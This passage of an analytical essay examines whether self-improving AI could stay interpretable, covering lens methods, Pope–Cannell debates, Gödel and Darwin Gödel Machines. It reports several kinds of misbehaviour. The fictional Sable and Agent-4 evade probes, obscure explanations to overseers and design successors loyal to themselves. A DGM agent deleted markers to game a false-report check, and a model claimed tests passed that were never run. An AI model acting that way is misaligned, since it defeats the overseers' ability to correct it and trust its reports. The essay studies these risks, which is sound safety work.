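The logit lens works only if early layers store information in the format that the last layer uses, and the toy model's first layer doesn't have to. After layer 1 the model could hold (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and layer 2 could then add (1, 0) to reach the same final state, (1, 1), and the same answer. But the lens would give "Paris" 67%, "cheese" 24% and "London" 9% after layer 1, which badly misrepresents a state that means "Paris or London".

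Belrose and colleagues report this problem in several families of real models, for which the lens fails to produce plausible predictions. In one version of GPT-Neo, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, it often just returned the most recent input word. One cause is what they call representational drift, in which the same feature may take different forms at different depths.

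Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small translator for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Aₗ is a table of numbers that can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and bₗ shifts it. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train each translator until its predictions match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible. In the toy example, Aₗ would turn (0, 1) back into (1, 0).

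The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion weights. Belrose and colleagues also identified the features that most affected the lens and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing these features tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens appears to pick up information that the model uses.

These results support a weaker version of Pope's premise. The formats inside a network can differ, but a simple conversion connects them. A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss, and it can also work on a modified model. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B were tested on Vicuna 13B, a version that other developers had trained further for conversation. On one of two test sets, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. People might therefore be able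 to read a lightly retrained successor with tools made for its parent, though a successor with a new architecture would be a harder test.

The shared format also has a simpler explanation than the parts' need to work together. In a transformer, every layer adds its update to the same list of numbers, and the output component reads that list at the end. This makes it easy for layers to keep to one format, though GPT-Neo shows that it doesn't force them to. Human engineers chose this design, and a system that redesigned its own architecture, the case that worried Cannell, could drop it.

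Even when the lens works, it shows what the model would currently predict but not why. In the toy example, it shows "Paris" pulling ahead without showing what layer 2 did to decide between the cities. A commenter on Pope's 2021 essay *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* called clues of this kind "ersatz" interpretability, in contrast to understanding a model from top to bottom. Pope replied that these are two ends of one spectrum. That seems right, but someone who has to approve a rewrite needs to be well along it toward full understanding. A reviewer who knew what the parent and successor each currently predict still wouldn't know whether they have the same goals.

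### Brains and modules

Pope's essay instead uses evidence from brains. Brains did not evolve to be easy to study, and researchers can't pause them, copy them or rerun them on new inputs. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and influenced its behaviour. Researchers have since found the same effect in every vertebrate they have tested. Pope concluded that powerful designs that people can interpret must exist and be fairly easy to find, and that engineers who aimed for them should do better than evolution.

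One commenter objected that a reward region only roughly matches the human concept of reward, and that relying on such a match in a superhuman AI could be disastrous. Pope answered that his point was about how much room current networks had to improve. The brain results support that more limited claim, but they don't show that anyone could follow a brain's reasoning well enough to approve a change to it.

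Brains are easier to study partly because different regions do different jobs. In his exchange with Cannell, Pope expected self-optimising networks to develop similar divisions, which would give people some of the modularity that Yudkowsky wanted. Cannell agreed that this specialisation probably makes the brain easier to interpret, but he attributed it to the need to keep wiring short, a constraint that ordinary computer hardware doesn't impose on a simulated network.

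Later work fits Cannell's explanation. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark developed a training method that gives each neuron a position and penalises long connections. Networks trained this way form compact modules that are visible in a diagram. Without such pressure, there is less reason to expect modules that match the parts engineers would draw. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 review, states that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components".

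### Training a strong model to be a good teacher

Pope also proposed a way to create the pressure deliberately. Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one, a process called knowledge distillation. Pope suggested training several students with different architectures, and then training the large model to be easier for them to imitate. The large model would have to adopt internal representations that other systems can easily learn.

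Suppose a model uses two neurons to keep track of trees and rocks. The first neuron holds tree + rock, and the second holds tree − rock. To recover "tree", a student has to learn to add the two and halve the result. If each neuron held one concept, the student could skip this step, and so could a person studying the network. With ten concepts mixed across ten neurons, they would avoid much more work.

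Developers would have a commercial reason to do this, because a good teacher model makes small models cheaper to produce. Pope thought the method would work even better on a self-improving system, which could search for architectures that weaker models can easily understand.

Cannell doubted that the readability would come without a trade-off. He argued that the brain already uses a form of distillation when the hippocampus trains the cortex, and that the regions most involved are among those that took longest to understand or remain mysterious. Pope answered that his proposal was different because, as far as he knew, nothing in the brain trains the teacher to be easier to learn from. Cannell replied that adding any training objective means giving something up, and that it would be surprising if the best design for performance were also the best for explanation.

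Pope's reply deals with the comparison to the brain, but not with the problem that the students are neural networks. Training a teacher to suit them makes it legible to neural networks, and Pope only hoped that it would become legible to people as well. Using students with many different architectures makes this more likely, since a format that suits all of them can't depend on the quirks of one. But the students might still share abilities that people lack, such as keeping track of thousands of quantities at once.

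In his essay, Pope suggested a more direct target. Researchers would find the neurons that seem to store a fact, suppress them, and measure how far the model's confidence in that fact falls. They could then train the model to increase that drop. This training would reward a network for being accessible to a tool that people use, but Pope warned that the network might learn to score well without becoming easier to understand.

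### Readable outputs and readable internals

Pope saw the main gap in his argument. "There's no reason that the raw internal representations have to be human interpretable," he wrote. His argument requires only that the network's own translators can convert them.

Cannell replied with an example. A computer from the 1950s and one from 2021 both accept and produce things that people can read, but the newer one is "enormously more difficult to understand at any deep level".

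Readable outputs do little by themselves to make a system's internals readable. A computer's graphics hardware, for example, is a kind of translator that turns numbers in memory into a picture. Pointed at the part of memory that holds a program, it would fill the screen with coloured noise, because those numbers aren't in picture format. Pope could fairly answer that a computer's components don't all use one format, while the parts of a neural network have a reason to share one, but the argument would then depend entirely on that shared format.

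Even a perfectly shared format might not be enough. Suppose the toy model's hidden state has a third number, and all three words have a 0 in that place. The states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 7) then give exactly the same scores, so the lens doesn't show the 7, even though every layer can use it. A real model has many more words than numbers in its hidden state, so very little would be completely invisible, but such information could still appear only as a faint preference for unrelated words. If the third number stood for something people have no concept of, even a better translator would have no word for it.

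The view therefore depends mainly on the premise that human language can express what the parts of the system pass to one another. The parts have reason to share a format because they need to work together, but this doesn't favour concepts that people have. Training on human writing does favour such concepts, because a model has to keep track of what people write about to predict what they write. That influence could fade in a system that learned mainly from its own experiments.

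Yudkowsky's design relies on the same premise. The AI's notes begin in the programmers' language, and they stay readable to people only if that language remains adequate for what the AI has to record. If its successors could use a denser notation, wanting to preserve its goals would not by itself give the AI a reason to keep the old one.

Cannell also conceded that he wasn't convinced interpretability was doomed and had been exploring something of a worst case. He called the prospects promising if self-improving systems turned out to resemble brains. His remaining doubts were about how complex the systems would become, how much more human effort it would take to understand them, and whether anyone would pay for that effort.

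## The view that the machine would understand itself in terms people cannot follow

Cannell's remaining doubts suggest a different outcome, in which a self-improving system keeps its workings clear enough for it to inspect but not for people to follow. Any of three obstacles could cause this, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Why people can't follow | What would help |
|---|---|---|
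| New concepts | The system uses ideas that people don't have | Teaching people those ideas |
| Size | The design has too many parts, or the parts are too entangled | More readers, or a way to divide the work |
| Speed | The design changes before anyone finishes studying it | Making the system wait |

The bit-counting routine became readable because it was four lines long, it didn't change, and its explanation used ideas that programmers already had.

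### Thoughts with different content

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI. Its developer has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models. While working on hard mathematics problems, Sable builds up many thoughts about how to think. Those thoughts end up in "a language in which the content differs", as the language of science differs from that of folk theory (passage reproduced in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). A trick that should have raised an alarm then fails.

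The folk theory of heat has one idea of how hot something is, while physics separates temperature from heat energy. A warm bath gives off far more heat as it cools than a cup of boiling water does. Someone who knew only the folk theory might look through a physicist's notes for the hotter object and pick the bath. They would be missing the distinction the notes rely on, even though the physicist had hidden nothing.

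An alarm inside an AI can fail for a similar reason. One common detector, called a probe, checks the network's internal numbers for a pattern that accompanied a certain kind of thought in earlier examples. Suppose plans to escape used to produce the numbers (1, 0), so engineers built a probe that raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 0.5. The system later reorganises its ideas, and the same plans now produce (0.2, 0.98). The probe does not raise an alarm, even though the system never tried to evade it. To train a new probe, engineers would need examples of the new pattern, and to label those examples they would have to recognise the thought behind it.

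Conitzer points out that in the story, the changed language mainly helps Sable get past such guardrails. Sable takes over by fairly ordinary steps that people can understand, presumably because the book has to be accessible and convincing.

Yudkowsky claims more broadly that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes this line and gives as its best guess that he rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts.

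Yudkowsky has also given a more graded version of this view. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and much less in concepts that involve the AI's own internals. For instance, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because ease isn't a feature of the outside world and the AI may have nothing like effort.

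If he is right, self-improvement would be especially hard for people to follow. A system that verifies a rewrite of itself has to reason about its own internals, so a reviewer would need the concepts that people are least likely to share with it. This is an expectation, not an experimental result, and training on human writing pushes a system toward concepts people share. Pope's argument about shared formats depends on that effect.

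The machine could still understand itself. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that present AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change if AIs keep getting smarter. For example, an AI produced by gradient descent might work out how to build "a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself". They don't claim that people would also be able to understand the new AI.

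### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, conjectured that networks become easier to read as they approach human ability and harder to read once they pass it. Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one input rises by one. Readability falls in somewhat larger models, which lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again in stronger models. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until networks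 reached roughly human-level performance, after which he thought they would move on to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

A crisp concept corresponds to something real and has a specific function in the network, so another AI, or the network itself, might read it easily. On Olah's curve, a system could therefore become more legible to itself while becoming less legible to people. But the comparison of image classifiers supports only the rising part of the curve. The final drop was a guess about systems that didn't yet exist.

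Hubinger suspected that the drop in readability would appear only with a human overseer. He suggested using an "amplified" overseer instead, roughly a person working with AI assistants, and thought that readability for such an overseer might keep rising or level off. The assistants would read the network and report to the person.

Olah was more hopeful about size. He believed that with enough work, people could turn a whole network into understandable code that was faithful to it. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. At 200 lines an hour and 1,600 working hours a year, one person would need about 94 years to read 30 million lines, but a hundred people could do it in a year.

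This estimate assumes that the readers can divide up the code. Suppose it has 1,000 parts, and each takes an hour to study. If the parts work independently, one person can finish in 1,000 hours. If each of the 499,500 pairs of parts also interacts in a way that takes an hour to work out, the job takes more than 300 working years. More readers would shorten the work, but then no single reader would know the whole design. A machine that could hold all of it in memory might not have this problem.

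### A white box that only the machine can use

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 forum post, warns that an AI might also turn its own network into code. In the post's scenario, the AI learns to interpret its network, writes down the algorithms it finds and replaces parts of the network with them. It can then improve those algorithms by reasoning about them, without expensive training runs.

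Salib predicts that AIs won't want to improve themselves, because they would have to train a new network with no guarantee that it would learn the right goals. An AI that could edit its existing code directly would avoid this problem.

The post claims that such an AI would understand itself better than people understand it, but not that people could never read the code. It warns that the AI's abilities would grow very quickly once it could read itself, while the methods people had used to align the original network would stop working. People might have the same code and still understand it far less well than the AI.

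The AI wouldn't have to convert its whole network into code. The post suggests that if the network had something like a "preferences box", that part could stay a neural network while the AI rewrote the parts that do its reasoning. The AI could then become much more capable without ever reading its own goals. A reviewer who understood all the new code would know how the system reasoned but not what its goals were.

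One commenter asked whether good interpretability would at least let people detect bad goals as they formed. The post's author agreed that this would be useful but doubted that a network represents its goals explicitly.

The author listed the assumptions behind the warning and said the shakiest was perhaps that code extracted from a network would run efficiently enough on available hardware, which is already very good at the matrix multiplications that networks use. The author's main proposal is to forbid AIs from examining their own weights. If that worked, it would block this route to rapid improvement, but a goal-preserving AI would also lose the self-legibility it needs to verify its successors.

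AI 2027 (2025), a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, includes a detailed version of this story, which is an illustration and not evidence. It compares its guesses about the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, whose goals are not the ones the company intended. Agent-4 must design its successor, Agent-5, and wants Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. At first Agent-4 faces much the same problem as Salib's paperclip maker. Its goals are a tangle of conflicting drives, it doesn't know which are its "real" goals, and it knows as little as people do about how goals work in an AI. It puts off most of these questions by designing Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

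Agent-4 also works out how its own network functions, and an explanatory box sketches four stages by which it might do so:

1. It runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks to develop theories of how they work.
2. It uses the results to find more efficient algorithms for the same tasks, including some that people don't know.
3. It finds out which of its techniques still work on larger networks.
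4. It applies those techniques to itself.

The resulting Agent-5 is a cross between a neural network and an ordinary program, much of it written in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". It is also more capable than Agent-4. An AI that understands a design can make large changes that gradient descent would never reach, because gradient descent can make only small changes that help immediately.

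AI 2027 explains in a side note that people at OpenBrain can still read all of the code but can't understand it. Agent-4 chose this kind of research partly because people would find it hard to follow. When they ask for explanations, it claims that the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. Some of the work is too complicated for people, but not all of it.

Besides the problems of new concepts, size and speed, an AI might deliberately explain itself badly. A reviewer who can't follow an explanation has no easy way to tell whether the subject is too hard or the AI is being obscure on purpose.

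The scenario also shows how Hubinger's amplified overseer could fail. Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds Agent-4's internal language as alien as people find Agent-3's. Probes flag possible deception, but they also raise false alarms, so the evidence stays inconclusive. OpenBrain could in principle use the techniques behind Agent-5 to build a better monitor. But Agent-3 doesn't understand those techniques well enough to build it, and giving the job to Agent-4 or Agent-5 would defeat the purpose.

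### Designs that change too fast to study

Cannell's worst case depends mainly on speed. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* opens with a short history of computer vision. Researchers designed increasingly complex programs by hand to recognise features in images until the 2010s, when networks that learned their own features replaced them. Cannell expected learned architectures to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He predicted that interpretability would fail and that the resulting descendant of deep learning would be "more of a black box, not less".

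In his exchange with Pope, Cannell explained that the difficulty would be analysing an architecture that changed rapidly and might be spread across several organisations, rather than a fixed one. He predicted that AI systems would eventually evolve faster than people could understand them. He wrote in 2021 that this might take a decade or more, but not a century.

How much this matters depends on how much of the design survives each change. Suppose a thorough study takes 90 days and the system adopts a new design every week, so it changes 12 times before the study is finished. If each change replaces a random 1% of the parts, about 89% of the original parts will remain and most of the study will still apply. If each change replaces 20%, only about 7% will remain.

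Pope expected much of what people understand about an AI to still apply after it improved itself. He argued that brain architecture varies so little between species that an expert on human brains can easily adapt to studying squirrels. He thought that only a few types of AI architecture would work well and that self-improving systems would stay close to them. Cannell replied that simulated networks, which don't have the brain's wiring limits, could change their structure far more flexibly.

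The record so far is closer to Pope's expectation, since most language models still use the transformer, a design from 2017. But people made most of those design choices, so this is weak evidence about how a system would redesign itself.

### Whether people could eventually understand

Conitzer describes three levels that recursive self-improvement might reach if it takes off. At the first, AI is a "supercharged" version of today's AI, much better at hacking and proving theorems but still mostly confined to the digital world. At the second, it acts much more directly in the physical world, perhaps running robot factories or sending out space probes, but it still reasons in terms people can understand.

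At the third level, people see the world changing but can't understand what is happening, because the AI thinks about it so differently. Conitzer compares asking for people's opinion to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it prefers dinner or a trip to the park, but that doesn't help with choosing a country.

Conitzer doesn't know how someone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not. Even a successful argument would only rule out new concepts, and an AI at the second level might still be too large or too fast for people to audit.

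The main argument against the third level is that human understanding is universal and merely slow. The physicist David Deutsch defends this position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out the same steps. Deutsch also holds that people can create explanations and can come to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, the dog is a bad comparison because dogs don't create explanations, and a more advanced mind would differ from a human one only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with tools.

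The claim about carrying out the steps is true but doesn't help a reader much. A network that uses a trillion weights for each token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce it. At one operation per second, a person would need about 63,000 years to do the same, and still wouldn't know why the network produced that token. Deutsch's position therefore depends on the claim about explanation. That claim has some support, since students now learn ideas that no one had a few centuries ago, and in experiments strong chess players have learned some new concepts from a chess program.

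In a footnote, Conitzer says he is "not so sure" about a similar view. He answers that people may already be at the limit of their intuition with quantum physics, where they can predict results but may miss what the theory makes possible. A reviewer of a rewritten AI might likewise predict its behaviour correctly in every case they thought of and still miss a dangerous ability that someone with a better feel for the design would have spotted.

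But people have kept finding new possibilities in quantum physics. Deutsch himself described a universal quantum computer in 1985, about sixty years after physicists worked out the theory's basic equations. Quantum physics is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit on human understanding, though someone deciding whether to approve an AI's rewrite of itself can't wait sixty years.

### How long an audit can take

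In AI 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how far reviewers could fall behind. If "several" means three, a month's work takes three months to check, so the reviewers' backlog of checking grows by two months every month.

By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of human thinking every week. The scenario puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, so together the copies would produce about 13 trillion words of thought a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so a thousand readers would see about one word in 108,000. Much of the rest might be routine, and a good summary could leave it out, but people would have to trust whatever wrote the summary.

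Overseers could instead make the AI wait for approval after each rewrite. If each review took a day, the million code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues considered would take more than 2,700 years. Hiring more reviewers would help only if it shortened each review, because the AI couldn't start the next rewrite until the previous one had passed.

People might approve changes they don't understand to avoid delays like these. Conitzer worries that they would let the process continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, he argues, people would find it very hard to resist the arguments of a superhuman AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after hearing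 that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

Cannell concluded that people would have to leave interpretation to AI systems they already trusted. This could keep up with a fast-changing design, but only as long as the trusted systems could understand the ones they were interpreting.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed improving the human readers instead. He agreed that no one could fully understand in advance what a seed AI would think of, since the point of building one is for it to have thoughts that are "categorically unavailable to us". The AI would have to treat raising human intelligence as a necessary part of each round of self-improvement. It would develop a test of whether people had roughly caught up with it, then find ways to change the human nervous system until people passed.

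If this worked, it would help people understand the AI's new concepts as well as keep up with its speed. But Cortese acknowledges that software is much easier to modify than a brain, so the AI would spend much of its time waiting for people. They would also have to let it redesign their brains before they could follow its reasoning.

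## The view that self-improvement needs no self-understanding

On the third view, an AI can improve itself without understanding itself. Natural selection produced brains without any understanding of how they work, and a computer system can also improve by trying out changes and keeping the ones that score better. Neither the system nor anyone else has to know why a change works. Cortese's AI would have to wait for people to understand it as well as it understands itself, but an AI that improves this way may not understand itself.

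If self-improvement needs no self-understanding, a system can improve itself without keeping its workings in a form it can check. For example, a Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change to itself and then tests the result, whereas a Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### A machine that waits for a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its utility function, which includes the cost of computing. It then works in three steps:

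1. The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the code.
2. For each one, it tries to prove that making this rewrite now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds, because leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search. Suppose its expected utility is 100 if it never changes, 110 if it makes a certain rewrite now, and 115 if it keeps looking for a better one. The statement it needs to prove, that making the rewrite now is better than leaving the code as it is, is then false, so it keeps searching.

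The proofs are easy to trust because the searcher can add to them only through six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem.

A Gödel machine starts with about as much self-legibility as a system could have, because it holds a complete formal description of itself, but it may not stay that legible. In a later article, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that the best rewrite could be one that destroys the proof searcher. For example, a machine with little time left might do better to use all of it on its task. Even this design keeps the ability to check rewrites only while that ability is worth the computing time it takes.

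The need for proof also makes the machine miss improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. So even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites, apart from the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs. A real machine would also miss any rewrite whose proof took too long to find. Schmidhuber wasn't worried, because he thought that without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But people constantly adopt improvements they have tested but never proved.

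### Replacing the proof with a trial

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the proof that a change will help because they consider it impossible in practice. Even an extra testing tool, which might seem certain to benefit a programming agent, may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. Whether it helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody can write axioms for that.

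Their system, the DGM, improves agents that write software. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a scaffold of ordinary code that the agent can edit. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. That agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
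2. The parent's logs from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

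After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, up from 20% for the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried the discovered agents on tests and with models that had not been used to select them.

| Test | Original agent | Discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
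| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent selected on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The archive matters because a useful change can look bad at first. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both children. When the experiment was run without the archive, one poor change made later progress harder.

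These results show that a system can accept useful rewrites without proving anything about them, but not that it can improve with no understanding at all. The language model reads the logs and the code before it proposes a feature, so its proposals are much better than random mutations. It understands the scaffold well enough to edit it, but no part of the loop examines the weights.

The accepted changes are also fairly easy for people to read. One lets the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Another has it attempt a task several times and use a second model to choose the best attempt. A programmer can see why either might help, even though the loop accepted them only for their results.

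### The agent that gamed a check

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long text to work from, it sometimes made up both a tool call and its result. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had never run them.

The researchers added a check for such false reports. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code put special markers in the record. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitations and, once it had none, up to 1 more for making real tool calls. The researchers hid the scoring code while the agents modified themselves, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code.

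Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 through real progress on the problem. Another, agent 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing, but the false reports continued.

This agent got the highest score. A quick reader might have approved the edit too, because its comment describes a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. But someone who knew what the markers were for could see from a few lines of code that the edit disabled the check. A reviewer would have had no such lines to read if the same change had happened inside the weights.

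### Newer systems

Later systems have changed what the loop selects and how much of itself it can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. An agent that scores 40% but whose descendants reach 55% may be a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose descendants do not improve on it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tried.

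Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the DGM, has since worked on a version that can also edit its method of improvement. In the DGM, people wrote the step that turns test logs into proposals, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this step into the code that the agent may rewrite. On programming tasks, the new system did about as well as the DGM. It did much better at predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper, scoring 0.71 against 0 for the unmodified DGM. The original agent also scored 0, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format.

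A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and used them to build agents that grade mathematical proofs. The best of these agents scored 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original improvement method made no progress. Transferring only the part of the hyperagents that makes improvements gave 0.62, so that part accounted for nearly all the benefit.

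That part had acquired what look like the beginnings of self-understanding. The hyperagents wrote code to track how each generation performed, and kept notes in English on what had gone wrong. One note records that generation 55 was accurate but "too harsh" on papers, that generation 64 had a better balance, and that the next step should combine them. So when selection could act on the method of improvement, it favoured agents that kept an account of their own changes. But these accounts are hypotheses about scores, and a hyperagent can act on one without confirming it.

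*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by the authors' company, Weco AI, that rewrites an agent for AI research. In 8 days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers developed over two years got 0.749. The agents worked to improve one set of scores, and the system accepted or rejected them using another set they never saw, which makes the acceptance test harder to game.

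On a separate family of tasks, the agents' rate of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended job, also fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. The drop is welcome, but it shows that selection on one measure can shift a behaviour that the measure leaves out, and nothing in the loop would have stopped the rate from rising instead.

Self-modification can also make an agent worse at some tasks. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent that could edit its own scaffold raised its accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 65.2% to 73.2% without seeing any benchmark scores. With benchmark scores to guide it, the agent improved on mathematics and programming, but its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

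Much of the evidence for this kind of self-improvement is weaker than it looks from the headline scores. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems that their developers described as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and only 22% checked the results of running the whole loop more than once. Of 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, just four compared the old and new methods from the same starting point on the same budget.

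### Wyeth's argument that learners become opaque

The code in these systems has stayed readable partly because the weights provide most of the capability and never change. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, argues that a system that starts out transparent won't stay transparent as it learns. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". He describes the argument as intuitive speculation with some scattered mathematical support.

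Part of that support is Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Wyeth argues that language models are not a counterexample, even though their training algorithm is quite simple, because the system that learns from a user's text is the trained model, which is very complicated.

Wyeth also appeals to compression. In English text a *u* nearly always follows a *q*, so a compression program can leave out most of those *u*s and lose nothing. The program could use any remaining regularity to shorten the text further, so a text compressed as far as possible has none left and looks random. If understanding the world involves compressing what one knows about it, a mind that understood a great deal would look like noise to anyone without the right machine to run it.

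A commenter on the essay gave a simpler version. An intelligent system has to know that tyres are usually black, along with a vast number of similar facts. Programmers must either write all these facts into the source code, which makes the code as complicated as the world, or include a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm may be short and clear, but the short, clear algorithm behind GPT-3 produced a network that hardly anyone would call transparent.

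In this picture, a person could read the learning rule, which determines how the system changes in response to evidence, but not the beliefs the system has learned. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have the same problem once most of its knowledge came from its own learning rather than from its programmers.

Legg's theorem implies that a good predictor must be large, but not that its parts must be obscure. An encyclopaedia is large too, and people can read any page of it. The compression argument applies fully only to a system that has removed every regularity, and a real system might keep some because they make its knowledge easier to use or revise. Keeping them would also help a system verify its successors.

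Wyeth's conclusion about safety doesn't depend on the content looking like noise. He argues that what matters is what a system optimises, and that a simple algorithm may not make this easier to see. Researchers know the exact formula they use to train a language model, but the trained model may optimise something else, as the agent that learned to collect keys did.

### What tests can miss

That agent also illustrates why good test results may not show whether a successor has kept its predecessor's goals. When keys were scarce, it behaved much like an agent whose goal was to open chests, and no number of further tests under that condition would have revealed the difference. If a rewrite made an agent faster but changed its goal from opening chests to collecting keys, its score would rise, and a loop like the DGM would probably keep the new version.

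Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about the DGM. They warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify a misalignment over generations. They also warn that repeated changes could make the agents' logic harder to interpret. A version may also fail a check that the previous one passed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists testing whether constraints last through repeated revisions as an open research problem.

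### Statistical limits on bad rewrites

Researchers have tried to limit how often a system that judges changes by trial accepts one it shouldn't. Even when a test measures the right thing, a useless change can pass by luck, and that small risk adds up over a long series of changes.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole series. Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and fixes the chance α of accepting it if it is no better than the current version. The test then uses fresh data. If the limit for the whole series is δ, the system can allow test number *k* a chance of

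αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. However many tests there are, these chances add up to less than 5%. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed their sum, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%. This holds even if the results of earlier tests influence which changes the system proposes next.

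However, later changes need stronger evidence. By the tenth test, the threshold α has fallen to 0.045%. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations, lowering the threshold from 5% to this level cut the chance of recognising a modest real improvement from 29% to 5%.

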